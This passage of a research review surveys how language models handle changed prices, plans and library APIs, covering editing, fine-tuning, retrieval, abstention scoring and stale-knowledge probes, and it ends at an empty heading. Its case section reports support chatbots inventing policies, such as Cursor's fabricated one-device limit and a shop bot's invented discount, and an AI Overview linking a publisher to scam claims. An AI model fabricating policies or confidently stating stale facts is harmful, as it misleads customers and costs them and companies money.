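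How an update should treat the old fact depends on the kind of fact. When a seller raises the price of its Pro plan from $10 to $12, the model should stop giving $10 as the current price. When pandas renames `applymap` to `map`, the model should learn the new name but also keep the old one, because projects pinned to pandas 2.0 still need it. An update that erased `applymap` would fix outdated answers but make the model give those projects a method name that their version doesn't have.

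*History Matters* (2023) gives each fact a start date and an end date. Its goal is that, after an update, the model gives the new fact for the present and the old one for dates when it was true. The main experiments on library changes don't check whether the model can still give the old fact, so a method can score well while making the model worse for projects pinned to an older version.

### Editing single facts

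The editing methods ROME and MEMIT treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "United Kingdom, prime minister, Rishi Sunak". They change the part of the model that stores the link so that the model produces a new object. A price fits this format well ("Pro plan, monthly price, $12"), but numbers may be hard to replace. *Carpe Diem* (2023), which studied further training on Wikipedia, found that models had particular trouble updating numbers and dates.

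Changed functions don't fit the short-answer format of model-editing methods. *CodeUpdateArena* (Liu, Pandit and colleagues, 2024) points out that even the more flexible methods are designed for answers of fewer than ten tokens, while the programs in its test averaged about 175. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) also calls methods like MEMIT "fundamentally inapplicable" to code. Experiments with code have therefore mostly used further training.

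### Training on documentation and on examples

Liu and colleagues tested whether a model could learn about a changed function and then use it. They had GPT-4 invent 161 changes to 54 real Python functions, because real changes would soon appear in new models' training data. For example, NumPy's `argsort` gained a `reverse` option. GPT-4 also wrote 670 programming problems for which the changes were useful. To exclude programs that worked without the change, a solution counted only if it passed every test with the changed function and failed at least one with the original.

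The team put the new documentation in the prompt, trained the model on that documentation, or trained it on solved problems that used the change. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved on the first attempt.

| Model | No information | Documentation in prompt | Trained on documentation | Trained on solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 4.4 | 6.7 | 4.3 | 22.9 |
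| DeepSeek-Coder v1 | 2.9 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 | 3.2 | 11.8 | 3.6 | 29.4 |

Training on documentation made almost no difference. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for a real Python library, cyclopts. Small models memorized a list of the library's functions and parameters, but a model with 4 billion parameters correctly named the parameter in a given position only 2.7 percent of the time. A model can apparently memorize a page of documentation without being able to use the facts on it.

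Training on solved problems helped much more, though some of the gain came from practice with this type of problem. In a smaller follow-up, DeepSeek-Coder v1.5's success rate rose to about 10 percent when it was trained only on problems about other changes, and to 35 percent when the training included the relevant change. The prompted models saw only documentation, so their results are not directly comparable with these. A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 58.7 percent with the documentation in its prompt, about twice the best result from training.

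The training often damaged other abilities. After training on solved problems to learn a single change, DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 solved 37 percent of a sample from HumanEval, a general programming test, down from 67 percent. CodeLlama's score fell from 40 to 17 percent, while DeepSeek-Coder v1 improved slightly.

### Training on real library changes

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *CODESYNC*, collected real changes to six Python libraries. Their program installed an older and a newer release of each library and compared each function's parameters in the two. It found about 6,000 changes, roughly 70 percent of them in PyTorch. It then searched GitHub for code that used the changed functions and kept the 220 functions with at least 15 usable examples. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each example in an old and a new form. For each function, ten pairs went into the training data and five into a test called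 CodeSyncBench.

In the test's three tasks, a model fills in a call's parameters, corrects an old call, or chooses the right call from four options. The team trained five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in five ways. Two were ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to write the new call. One of these used LoRA, which saves memory by training a small set of added weights. The other three methods (DPO, ORPO and SimPO) use both the old and new calls to train the model to prefer the new one.

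On the fill-in task, the models scored 6 to 8 out of 100 before training and 24 to 32 after training with the best method for each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 19 without this training. The score measures how closely a call's wording matches the reference answer, so a working call can lose points for being written differently. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the training calls and the reference answers, so some of the improvement may come from learning its style.

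The multiple-choice results suggest that the models learned less than the fill-in scores imply. Even with the best method for each model, four of the five chose correctly on the first try only 25 to 38 percent of the time, and random guessing would give 25 percent. The fifth, DeepSeek-Coder, fell from 31 percent to below 8 percent because it followed the instructions less well after training.

In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and method, the trained model kept at least 90 percent of its original HumanEval score when it had five tries per problem. The losses could be larger with one try, as when ordinary fine-tuning lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 52 to 37 percent.

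Training a model to prefer the new call could directly harm projects pinned to an older release. CodeSyncBench wouldn't detect this, because it always treats the new call as correct. A fairer test would name a release in each question and include releases from before the change.

The need for examples also limits this approach. Fewer than 4 percent of the changes had enough real code to qualify. In a follow-up, five training examples per function gave fairly poor results, ten did better and more than ten added little. A function that changed last week may have no examples outside its documentation, and that kind of text didn't help in CodeUpdateArena. Another model could write examples, but someone would have to check that they worked.

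### Training compared with retrieval

Tang and colleagues used EvoWiki's changed facts to compare training with retrieval. They trained two small models either on current Wikipedia pages or on questions and answers that Llama wrote from those pages. The table shows the percentage of questions about a single changed fact that the models answered with the current fact.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
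|---|---|---|
| Memory, no extra training | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| Memory, trained on pages | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| Memory, trained on questions | 8.5 | 10.8 |
| Retrieval, no extra training | 49.0 | 52.4 |
| Retrieval, trained on pages | 44.1 | 52.9 |
| Retrieval, trained on questions | 57.2 | 61.8 |

Retrieval helped far more than training. Training seems to have strengthened old facts along with new ones. Training Llama on questions and then on pages raised its share of current answers from 7.0 to 10.3 percent, but the published scores imply that its share of outdated answers rose about as much, from 17.7 to 20.9 percent. One likely reason is that a current Wikipedia page about an athlete still lists former teams. Release notes and price announcements often mention the old value too, so training on them could have the same effect.

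Tang and colleagues conclude that training and retrieval work well together. On changed facts, training on questions improved scores with retrieval, but training on pages lowered Llama's score by five points and barely changed Mistral's. Training on questions also raised Llama's score with retrieval on unchanged facts, from 78 to 83 percent, so part of the gain on changed facts probably came from practice at answering questions. Still, *StreamingQA* also found that retrieval worked better with a retrained model than with an outdated one.

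### Training a model to use the page it receives

Lin, Li and Ng (2025), in *DynaQuest*, tried to improve how a model weighs retrieved text against its memory. They altered the supporting documents for existing questions. In some, they replaced the correct answer with an unrelated name or with the answer for another period. In others, they removed the answer so that the model had to rely on memory.

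They then used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely:

| Model's answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Exactly right | 5 |
| Partly matches the right answer | 4 |
| Wrong, but copied from documents that contain the right answer | 2.5 |
| Not in the documents, though the right answer is | −2.5 |
| Copied from documents that lack the right answer | −2.5 |
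| Anything else | 0 |

Suppose an altered price page lists Pro at $17 and Business at $25, and the model learned a price of $12 for Pro in earlier training. Answering $17 earns 5 points and answering $12 loses 2.5, which trains the model to use the page over its memory. But answering $25 earns 2.5 points, so the model is rewarded for giving the price of the wrong plan. If the page has no price for Pro, a wrong guess from memory scores zero, the same as "I don't know", and a correct guess earns 5, so the scoring encourages guessing. Anyone using this method for prices would need to change both rules.

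Lin and colleagues tested the method on questions about facts that had changed on Wikipedia between August and October 2024. With full web pages in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the right answer 50.9 percent of the time on average. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 53.0 percent and reinforcement learning to 54.5 percent. Giving the original model full pages instead of short passages helped much more, raising its score from 39.0 to 50.9 percent.

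### Training with dates or versions

An older idea is to label training text with its date so a model can learn when each fact was true. *TIME* (2026) cites a 2022 language model that Dhingra and colleagues trained this way. With labeled text, a model could learn that Pro cost $10 in 2024 and $12 in 2026 without treating the two prices as contradictory.

Some recent projects instead train a separate model for each year. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve sets of training text, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, each limited to web pages that a crawler had collected by that year. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) uses these models along with ChronoGPT, a family of 26 models covering 1999 to 2024. The training text shouldn't cover events after a model's year, so the models are useful for testing financial predictions without hindsight. But they can still give outdated answers, because crawlers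 also collect old pages. Yearly models are also too coarse for many software questions, since pandas 2.0 and 2.1 both came out in 2023.

At least one released model, Muse-Glimmer, depends heavily on a date in its standard prompt. The prompt includes a block with the model's knowledge cutoff and today's date. When Phan and Nguyen removed the block, 89 percent of the model's answers on one task about Vietnam's reform gave only the old place. When they put in a date from before the reform, 99 percent of the answers did.

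None of these projects labels code with the library release it was written for. CodeSync notes that the release is hard to determine for code found on GitHub. But the `requirements.txt` files that Cipollone and colleagues collected contain this information for many software projects, so researchers could use them to build labeled training data.

### Cost, damage and delay

Updating an existing large model can take much less computing than retraining it from scratch. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 billion parameters on web pages from May 2013 to July 2024, one month at a time. When half of each update's text was new and half was older, the updated models did about as well on general web text as models retrained from scratch every two years, and used 2.6 times less computing.

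The best mix depended on the subject, though. Including older text made the models better at predicting NumPy's documentation but worse at predicting PyTorch's, which is a much younger library. Any mix for a single general model would therefore be a compromise. Li and colleagues suggest that adding dates to the training documents might help.

Retraining may also damage other knowledge less than the CodeUpdateArena results suggest. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, 2026) trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on web pages from after their cutoffs. Each model's average across 13 general tests stayed within one percentage point of its original score, and five of the six got better at answering questions about recent news.

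These averages combine gains with losses. Across all the training runs, the models lost about 0.6 correct answers for every one they gained. Llama 3.1 8B went from wrong to right on 16.0 percent of true-or-false questions about news after its cutoff, and from right to wrong on 14.2 percent. Some of these changes were probably just different guesses. The training text consisted of educational pages and was meant to exclude commercial ones, so it probably contained few price lists.

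It is unclear how well these findings apply to leading commercial models, since none of these teams retrained a model with more than 14 billion parameters. Öncel and colleagues found that models with more original training for their size tended to learn less from updates, with one exception. If that pattern holds, heavily trained commercial models could be harder to update.

Delay is harder to solve. Suppose a developer updates a model every month and needs half a month to train and test each update. The model's knowledge would be about one month old on average. In the earlier example of prices that change once a year, about 8 percent would have changed in that time, compared with 39 percent after six months. But Cursor clarified its new pricing only two weeks after introducing it, so a monthly update could easily have missed everything in between.

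A model needs the current page for facts that change this quickly. More frequent training would help most when a model doesn't detect that it should search, such as when it writes an old function call that still runs.

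## Experiments on knowing when not to answer

A model that doesn't have the current price can avoid giving a wrong one by declining to answer. To do this reliably, it needs three separate abilities. Suppose a customer asks what the Pro plan of a note-taking service costs. If the model never learned the price, it has to recognize that it lacks the fact. If it did learn a price, it has to recognize that prices change. And if the seller has since raised the price from $10 to $12, it has to detect that the $10 it learned is out of date.

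That last ability is the hardest to acquire, because the model's weights contain nothing about changes made after the training cutoff. Without new information, the model can only estimate how likely it is that the price has changed.

### Why confidence isn't enough

Many methods for deciding when a model should abstain use its confidence, such as the probability it assigns to its own answer. This makes sense for facts the model never learned, because it will usually spread probability over many guesses. But if every page in the training data gave a product's price as $10, the model will be confident in $10, and just as confident after the seller raises the price.

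A model can therefore be well calibrated on its cutoff date and badly calibrated later. Of the prices a model gives with 95 percent confidence, 95 percent might be right on the cutoff date. If each price changes once a year on average, as in the earlier illustration, only about 58 percent will still be right after six months and 13 percent after two years, but the model's confidence in each will still be 95 percent.

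In Kalai and colleagues' check, a model abstains if its two answers to the same question disagree. This doesn't solve the problem of outdated answers, because a model that learned the old price well will probably give it both times.

A better approach would lower the model's confidence as the fact ages. In this example, the model should assign only 58 percent confidence to a price six months after its cutoff. Calculating that figure requires today's date, the model's cutoff and roughly how often such prices change.

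### Predicting which answers will change

Large models can usually tell whether a question has a permanent answer. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) collected real questions from users of an AI assistant and had trained linguists label each answer as permanent or changeable. Twelve models then sorted the test questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.64, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.88 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.81, but the smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.67.

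The models' confidence contained little of this information. Across 11 open models, the correlation between uncertainty and changeable answers was only 0.17 to 0.35.

Pletenev and colleagues also put 400 questions to GPT-4o through its web interface and recorded when it searched the web. Whether the answer could change predicted searches well, with a correlation of at least 0.66. The uncertainty measures reached at most 0.36, but they apparently came from the open models, so this doesn't show whether GPT-4o's own uncertainty also affected when it searched. If assistants search mainly when an answer looks changeable, they may look up a price but not a function name, which looks permanent.

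Knowing that an answer can change also doesn't show whether the model has it wrong. On six older question sets, this information alone was no better than chance at separating Llama 3.1 8B's right answers from its wrong ones, and adding it to confidence measures helped only slightly. Only about 10 percent of those questions had answers that could change, so there was little room for improvement.

#### How soon an answer will change

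A month-old subscription price is much more likely to be right than a month-old stock price. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) present RecencyQA, a set of 4,031 questions sorted into twelve classes by how soon the answer is likely to change, from "within an hour" to "never".

How quickly an answer changes can also depend on the circumstances. The answer to "Who is leading the Olympic medal table?" can change within hours during the Games but doesn't change between them. RecencyQA calls such questions *non-stationary* and includes 1,121 of them. Its other questions, such as one about the date of an annual conference, are *stationary*.

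Some software questions are probably non-stationary too. A subscription's terms may stay the same for a year and then change twice in a month, as when Cursor repriced its Pro plan and published a clarification two weeks later. A model with information about the first announcement would have had good reason to predict another change soon.

Six open models, all fairly old, predicted the class from the question alone. Gemma 3 27B did best, choosing the right class 52 percent of the time when the prompt included a few examples. It was right or one class off 79 percent of the time. An error of one class often wouldn't matter, because an assistant should check a price whether it usually lasts "a few months" or "a year".

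Gemma did much worse when it had to adjust its answer to the context. For each non-stationary question, Piryani and colleagues wrote two short contexts that called for different classes. Gemma chose correctly in 47 percent of the first contexts and 45 percent of the second, but it got both right for only 15 percent of questions. If its two answers had been independent, it would have got both right for about 21 percent. One likely explanation is that it often gave the same class in both contexts, which could be right in only one.

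The labels are uncertain. Llama 3.3 70B classified each question 13 times, and any variation in its answers could get a question labeled non-stationary, even if three other models had labeled it stationary. Some of this variation may only reflect inconsistent choices between neighboring classes. Six graduate students checked a sample of 240 questions, with three students per question, and their majority choice matched the class in 76 percent of cases and the stationarity label in 78 percent. A perfect model would therefore score well below 100 percent, but labeling errors alone can't explain a result as low as 15 percent.

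### Detecting outdated answers

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* tests whether a model's internal state is a better warning of outdated knowledge than its confidence. The study uses 3,511 questions about 1,342 Wikidata facts, each with a dated history. The facts concern heads of government, sports coaches, chairpersons and owners. A few involve products, such as who owned the laptop brand Dynabook in 2020, but none involve prices, plans or features.

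The study divides most answers into five *knowledge states*, depending on whether the fact has changed since the model's cutoff and where the answer falls in the fact's history. Suppose the Pro plan cost $8 until 2023, then $10 until March 2026, and $12 since. The table shows how the study would classify two models' answers about the current price.

| Answer | Model with a January 2025 cutoff | Model with a June 2026 cutoff |
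|---|---|---|
| $12 | correct, outside the five states | stable-correct |
| $10 | obsolete-current | anachronism |
| $8 | stale-recall | anachronism |
| $11 | confabulation | outside the five states |

The $8 and $10 answers are all outdated, but the fix depends on the model. The older model can't give the $12 price without new information. The newer model may already have that price in its weights, so adding a date to the question might be enough to get it.

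#### How the detector works

As a model processes a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*. The research team recorded the hidden state at the start of each answer and trained a simple program, a *linear probe*, to predict from it whether the fact had changed since the cutoff:

probability of change = *σ*(**w** · **h** + *b*)

Here **h** is the hidden state, **w** contains a weight for each number in **h**, *b* is a constant, and *σ* converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The team trained the probe on 80 percent of the facts and tested it on the rest. They used only questions about years after the cutoff, because otherwise the probe could have learned that questions about recent years usually involve changed facts.

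The study reports accuracy as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen changed fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing would give 0.5. The probe scored between 0.80 and 0.93 on six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024. Eleven methods based on confidence, consistency or signs of truthfulness averaged 0.49 to 0.56. One of them compares the meanings of several answers to the same question, much like Kalai and colleagues' check.

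Stale recall shows why those methods failed. A threshold meant to flag uncertain answers missed 55 percent of the stale-recall answers, and the models' certainty was higher for 31 percent of them than for a typical correct answer.

A second probe distinguished answers that were once true (stale recall) from invented ones (confabulations) with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. This suggests that a model's hidden states can help tell the two apart, even when both sound equally confident. However, a once-true answer would also count as a confabulation if it were missing from Wikidata's history.

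#### What the detector may be detecting

The probe can't detect a change that happened after training, so it must rely on signs that a change was likely. One obvious sign is how often the fact changed in the past. To test this, the team used the formula 1 − e<sup>−*ρt*</sup>, where *ρ* is the number of past changes per year and *t* is the number of years since the cutoff. The example of prices that change once a year uses the same calculation.

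On facts that had changed before the cutoff, the formula scored 0.71, better than any confidence method, but the probe scored 0.91. On facts with no earlier changes, the formula was useless and the probe scored 0.78, so the probe uses something beyond past frequency. It may pick up hints in the training text, such as an approaching election or the end of a coach's contract. For software, an announcement of a future price rise could be such a hint.

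The team also simulated an assistant that can look up only 20 percent of its answers. If it chose them at random, it would catch about 20 percent of the outdated ones.

| How the assistant chooses what to look up | Outdated answers caught |
|---|---|
| The probe | 63% |
| The formula based on past changes | 49% |
| The model's uncertainty | 45% |
| A probe trained to predict correctness | 29% |

Uncertainty did better in this simulation than expected from its near-chance AUROC, possibly because the simulation counts wrong answers, while the AUROC measures only how well uncertainty detects changed facts. Even the probe missed more than a third of the outdated answers.

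Some evidence suggests the method could work for other kinds of facts. In a larger version of the study with 18 kinds, a probe trained on 17 of them scored 0.82 on average on the one left out. But its accuracy fell from 0.95 for the facts that training text most often mentioned with a date to 0.78 for those least often mentioned with one. Prices at small software companies would probably be in the second group. The study leaves software APIs and larger models to future work.

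The probe also requires access to a model's hidden states, which companies rarely offer for commercial models. The formula requires only a record of past changes, so a company could already apply it to its own price history.

### Penalizing wrong answers in a general test

Tests that subtract points for wrong answers can show whether newer models have become better at abstaining. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such test for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including business, law and software engineering, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Models answer in their own words without tools.

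A correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining counts as zero. This scoring is the same as Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 50 percent. The total, scaled to 100 questions, is the *net score*. The test also reports a *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right.

The leading models scored only slightly above zero when the original test came out (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The two versions aren't directly comparable, but the new one removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so the improvement is real and probably larger than the scores suggest.

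The top models got their scores in different ways. The published figures imply these approximate results per 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |

Fable 5.1 got more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Fable 5.1 would score higher, 68 to 59, if errors carried no penalty, but Gemini 4 Carbon would lead by about 45 to 2 if each error lost three points.

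A newer model's gains and losses can also cancel out. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2 percent compared with 65.4) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6 percent compared with 63.6). Fable 5.1 therefore gave about 1.8 more correct answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so the two models' net scores were level. The older model would have been better for anyone who loses more from a wrong price than they gain from a right one.

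A model can have a low hallucination rate without being able to answer many questions correctly. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of 0 percent. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on an older list from Artificial Analysis, at 1 percent.

The published results also aren't broken down by how often the correct answers change. A model could score well by declining questions about obscure facts and still confidently give last year's price for a popular product.

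### Scoring assistants on prices

The same scoring works for the prices that three assistants gave from memory in Toolradar's September 2026 test. At a confidence threshold of *t*, a correct price earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong price loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

GPT-5.5, for example, gave 9 correct prices and 2 wrong ones. At a threshold of 75 percent, each error subtracts 3 points, so its score is 9 − 2 × 3 = 3 points on 70 questions, or 4.3 per 100. The table shows the scores per 100 questions for all three assistants.

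| Threshold | Cost of a wrong price | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 points | 12.9 | 47.1 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1 point | 10.0 | 11.4 | −4.3 |
| 75% | 3 points | 4.3 | −60.0 | −15.7 |
| 90% | 9 points | −12.9 | −274.3 | −50.0 |

Claude Sonnet 5 gave 33 correct prices, which puts it far ahead if wrong answers carry no penalty. But it also gave 25 wrong prices, so it loses its lead over GPT-5.5 when the penalty for each wrong price is slightly more than one point, and it comes last when the penalty is three points. With a nine-point penalty, declining every question would score better than all three assistants.

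Which assistant is better therefore depends on the consequences of a wrong answer. A wrong price may waste only a few minutes for someone making a rough list of products to compare, since they will see the real price before paying, but it could do much more harm to someone setting next year's software budget for 500 employees.

The close result at one point is weak evidence, because GPT-5.5 would score 12.9 at that threshold, ahead of Claude, if its DocuSign answer counted as a correct monthly price. Claude's low scores at higher penalties are less sensitive to one or two grading errors.

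The prompts also didn't mention any penalty for wrong answers. Claude might have declined more often if the prompt had warned that it would lose three points for a wrong price. The table therefore shows how useful the recorded answers would be to different people, but gives little evidence of how well each model could adapt to a stated penalty.

### Alternatives to declining

Declining to answer also has drawbacks. A person who asked GPT-5.5 about all 70 products would have had to look up 59 prices elsewhere. Toolradar similarly argues that an agent that only reports uncertainty can't finish its task. If an assistant refuses too often, people may also start to ignore its refusals or switch to one that guesses more.

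#### Giving the value with its date

An assistant can give the price it learned and say how old the information is: "Pro cost $10 a month in early 2025, but the price may have changed." If the date is right, the answer stays true after the price rises. It also gives the customer a rough figure, which may be all they need.

A model often lacks information about when a price was true. Its cutoff date isn't a safe substitute, because much of its training text may be years older. "As of January 2026, Pro costs $10" would be false if the seller had raised the price in 2025. A more careful answer would give the cutoff only as the latest date the information could come from.

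Dates are more reliable when the assistant gets the price from a document or database. Toolradar's price feed, for example, returns the plan's name, its price and the date of the last check. A customer can then decide whether a check from last week is recent enough.

However, tests may discourage answers that say what date a price is from. Under Toolradar's published rules, a specific price that doesn't match the current one counts as wrong, and the rules have no separate category for a price given with a warning about its age. The $10 answer above would apparently get the same mark as one stating without a warning that Pro costs $10 today. A fairer test would check whether the price was right on the stated date and whether the answer warned that it might have changed.

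#### Asking about the version or plan

When the right answer depends on something the customer hasn't mentioned, the assistant can ask. "Can I dial in by phone?" has different answers for Zoom's free and paid plans, so even an assistant that knew the price list perfectly would need to know which plan the customer has. A clarifying question might also have prevented many of the disagreements about plans and billing periods that BeSeenByAI found.

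If there are only two or three possible answers, the assistant can give them all instead of asking the user to clarify: "40 minutes on Basic, 30 hours on Pro and Business." A coding agent should read the library's version from the project's files before it asks the programmer. Asking is most useful when there are too many possibilities to list, or when the next step is hard to undo, such as buying a subscription.

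A clarifying question also can't fix outdated information. A customer who replies "Pro, paid monthly" has specified the plan and billing period, but the model may still give the old price.

#### Searching

Searching is usually the best choice when a current price exists and the assistant has web access. It makes sense if the expected cost of a wrong answer is greater than the cost of the search:

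chance that the remembered answer is wrong × cost of an error > cost of searching

Suppose a wrong price wastes $5 of someone's time and a search costs $0.50, about as much as Siteline's agent spent on its difficult search for Zendesk's prices. Searching is then worthwhile if the remembered price has more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong. For a price that changes once a year on average, the chance that it has changed passes 10 percent about five and a half weeks after the cutoff. Developers usually release models later than that, so an assistant should search for such a price from its first day in use.

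A fact that changes once in 50 years has only about a 1 percent chance of changing within six months, so a model that learned it well can answer from memory. Predictions like those in RecencyQA could help here, because even a rough estimate of how often an answer changes would separate facts like this from those that change often.

The calculation assumes that the search finds the right answer. If it finds only old pages or a seller that publishes no price, the assistant should report what it found, with dates, without guessing the current price.

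## Cases in which people acted on wrong product facts

Case reports describe what happened to a few people who acted on wrong answers, which tests don't track. A tribunal's decision or a founder's own account can show that a wrong answer cost someone money and how the loss happened. We can't tell from these reports how often this happens, because nobody knows how many other people asked the same system and got a correct answer. People also rarely sue or write about small losses, such as paying $20 too much because of a wrong price, so the public cases lean toward well-known companies, angry customers and people who kept a record.

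### Customers misled by a company's own chatbot

The best-documented case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website that day. The site's chatbot replied that passengers who had already traveled could still get the reduced bereavement fare if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which stated that the policy didn't cover requests made after the trip.

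Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a total of 1,640.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the discount on November 17. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides couldn't agree on a refund. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The damages should have been $20 higher, because the decision contains two $10 addition errors in the airline's favor.

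It is unclear whether Air Canada's chatbot made up the refund policy or repeated an outdated one. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) calls the policy fabricated, and people often cite the case as an AI hallucination. But Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and November 2022 was early for an airline to have a language model answering customers. The reply may have come from a script written under an older policy. The case therefore matters more for the law than as evidence about language models.

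Cursor's support bot is a clearer example of fabrication. In April 2025 the code editor began logging some customers out when they switched computers. Those who wrote to support got an AI-written email signed "Sam". According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Cursor had no such limit. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reports that Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologized on Reddit and blamed the logouts on a bug.

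The invented limit was easy to believe because it explained something customers had already seen. It was also hard to check, since companies have no reason to publish a list of limits they don't impose.

*A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes reports of customers canceling their Cursor subscriptions. CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* quotes one customer who used ten machines at once and was leaving to avoid paying for ten subscriptions. Nobody has published a count of cancellations, and some people who said they were leaving may have stayed once Cursor corrected the answer.

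Many wrong answers probably only waste time. In an undated post, the software company Panic described asking WordPress how to change the look of its email newsletters. The support bot named two settings, and the person asking searched for them without success before a human employee explained that no such settings existed.

The company itself can lose money. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article from a law journal at Syracuse University, discusses a British shop whose chat assistant reportedly invented an 80 percent discount in early 2026. A customer then placed an order worth more than £8,000. If that was the full price, honoring the discount would cost the shop about £6,400. The article takes these details from an anonymous Reddit post, so they are much weaker evidence than a tribunal's findings.

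Of these errors, only Cursor's invented limit concerns what a software subscription includes, and none concerns a license or a discontinued feature. Such mistakes may rarely become public, because a company that buys the wrong plan can often fix the problem by paying for an upgrade and has little reason to tell anyone.

### Wrong claims about someone else's product

A general assistant's wrong answer can also cause trouble for a company that had no part in it. Soundslice, a music-learning website, has a scanner that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that people can play back and edit. In 2025 its founder began finding failed uploads that were screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing ASCII tablature, which is guitar music written in ordinary keyboard characters. Soundslice had never supported that format.

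The founder was puzzled for weeks, until trying ChatGPT and finding that it was telling people to create a Soundslice account and import their tablature. Holovaty (2025) explains in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* that the company considered posting disclaimers but decided to build the importer, which had been near the bottom of its list for the year. The false information took up the developers' time and disappointed new users who had signed up for a missing feature. Holovaty gives no figures for either effect.

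ChatGPT's answer was false when people first received it, but it became true once Soundslice released the importer. A test that used today's feature list would mark the same answer correct.

Soundslice found the error because people tried to use the feature, and their attempts showed up in its logs. The opposite error, in which an assistant tells a buyer that a product lacks a feature it has, would be much harder to notice because the buyer may never visit the site.

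Some false claims also damage a company's reputation. In January 2026, people searched Google for a German publisher's shop together with the word for "scam", a combination Google's search box suggested. They got an AI Overview, the summary Google shows above its search results, which began with confirmation of the suspicion. It included claims that the publisher lured customers into unwanted subscriptions and failed to unlock digital content they had paid for.

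The first source listed in the overview was a law firm's warning about a different company. A Munich court, LG München I (2026), found that none of the linked pages connected the publisher with that company. The judgment doesn't identify any customer who believed the overview, so it shows how the error arose but not how it affected sales. BeSeenByAI found the same kind of mix-up when it asked assistants about prices.

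### Bad advice about software packages

Programmers usually install libraries as *packages* from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. When someone finds a security flaw in a package, its makers normally publish a fixed release. The details of the flaw often become public too, which helps attackers find projects that still use the old release.

A model whose training ended before a flaw was fixed may advise a programmer to keep using the flawed version. The program still works, so nothing alerts the programmer to the flaw.

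Sonatype, which sells data about packages and their flaws, tested how often models give this kind of poor advice. For *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale*, it collected about 37,000 combinations of package and release from business applications in use in mid-2025. It gave each combination to seven models without live data and asked which release the project should use. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

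About a quarter of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 named a release that didn't exist. The best of the newer models did so about 6 percent of the time. The share of recommendations to change nothing rose from about 17 percent in the earlier models to about 33 percent in the newest.

When a model recommends a release that doesn't exist, the installation fails and the programmer finds out immediately, so the error usually does little damage. Advice to leave a package unchanged can do more harm, although 93 to 95 percent of these recommendations concerned releases with no known vulnerabilities. For an application with 300 packages, one of the newest models might recommend no change for 100 of them, and 5 to 7 of those would have a known vulnerability.

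The most cautious models each left 800 to 900 serious vulnerabilities in place this way. Sonatype's own system, which uses live data on releases and flaws, would have removed more than half of them. Some of the remaining vulnerabilities had no safe upgrade, so the models' advice was reasonable for those packages.

Two recent models from different developers, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, recommended no change for the same 356 packages with serious flaws. These packages accounted for about 59 percent of Claude's errors of this kind and 66 percent of Gemini's, so a second model would often have given the same bad advice.

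It is unclear whether the newer models' caution made software less safe overall, because Sonatype's totals conflict. In one part of the study, following all of a model's advice left about 4,100 serious vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 5,300 with the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. In another part, the totals range from 10,830 to 14,325 across the models, and the older GPT-5 ranks best.

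#### What live data changed

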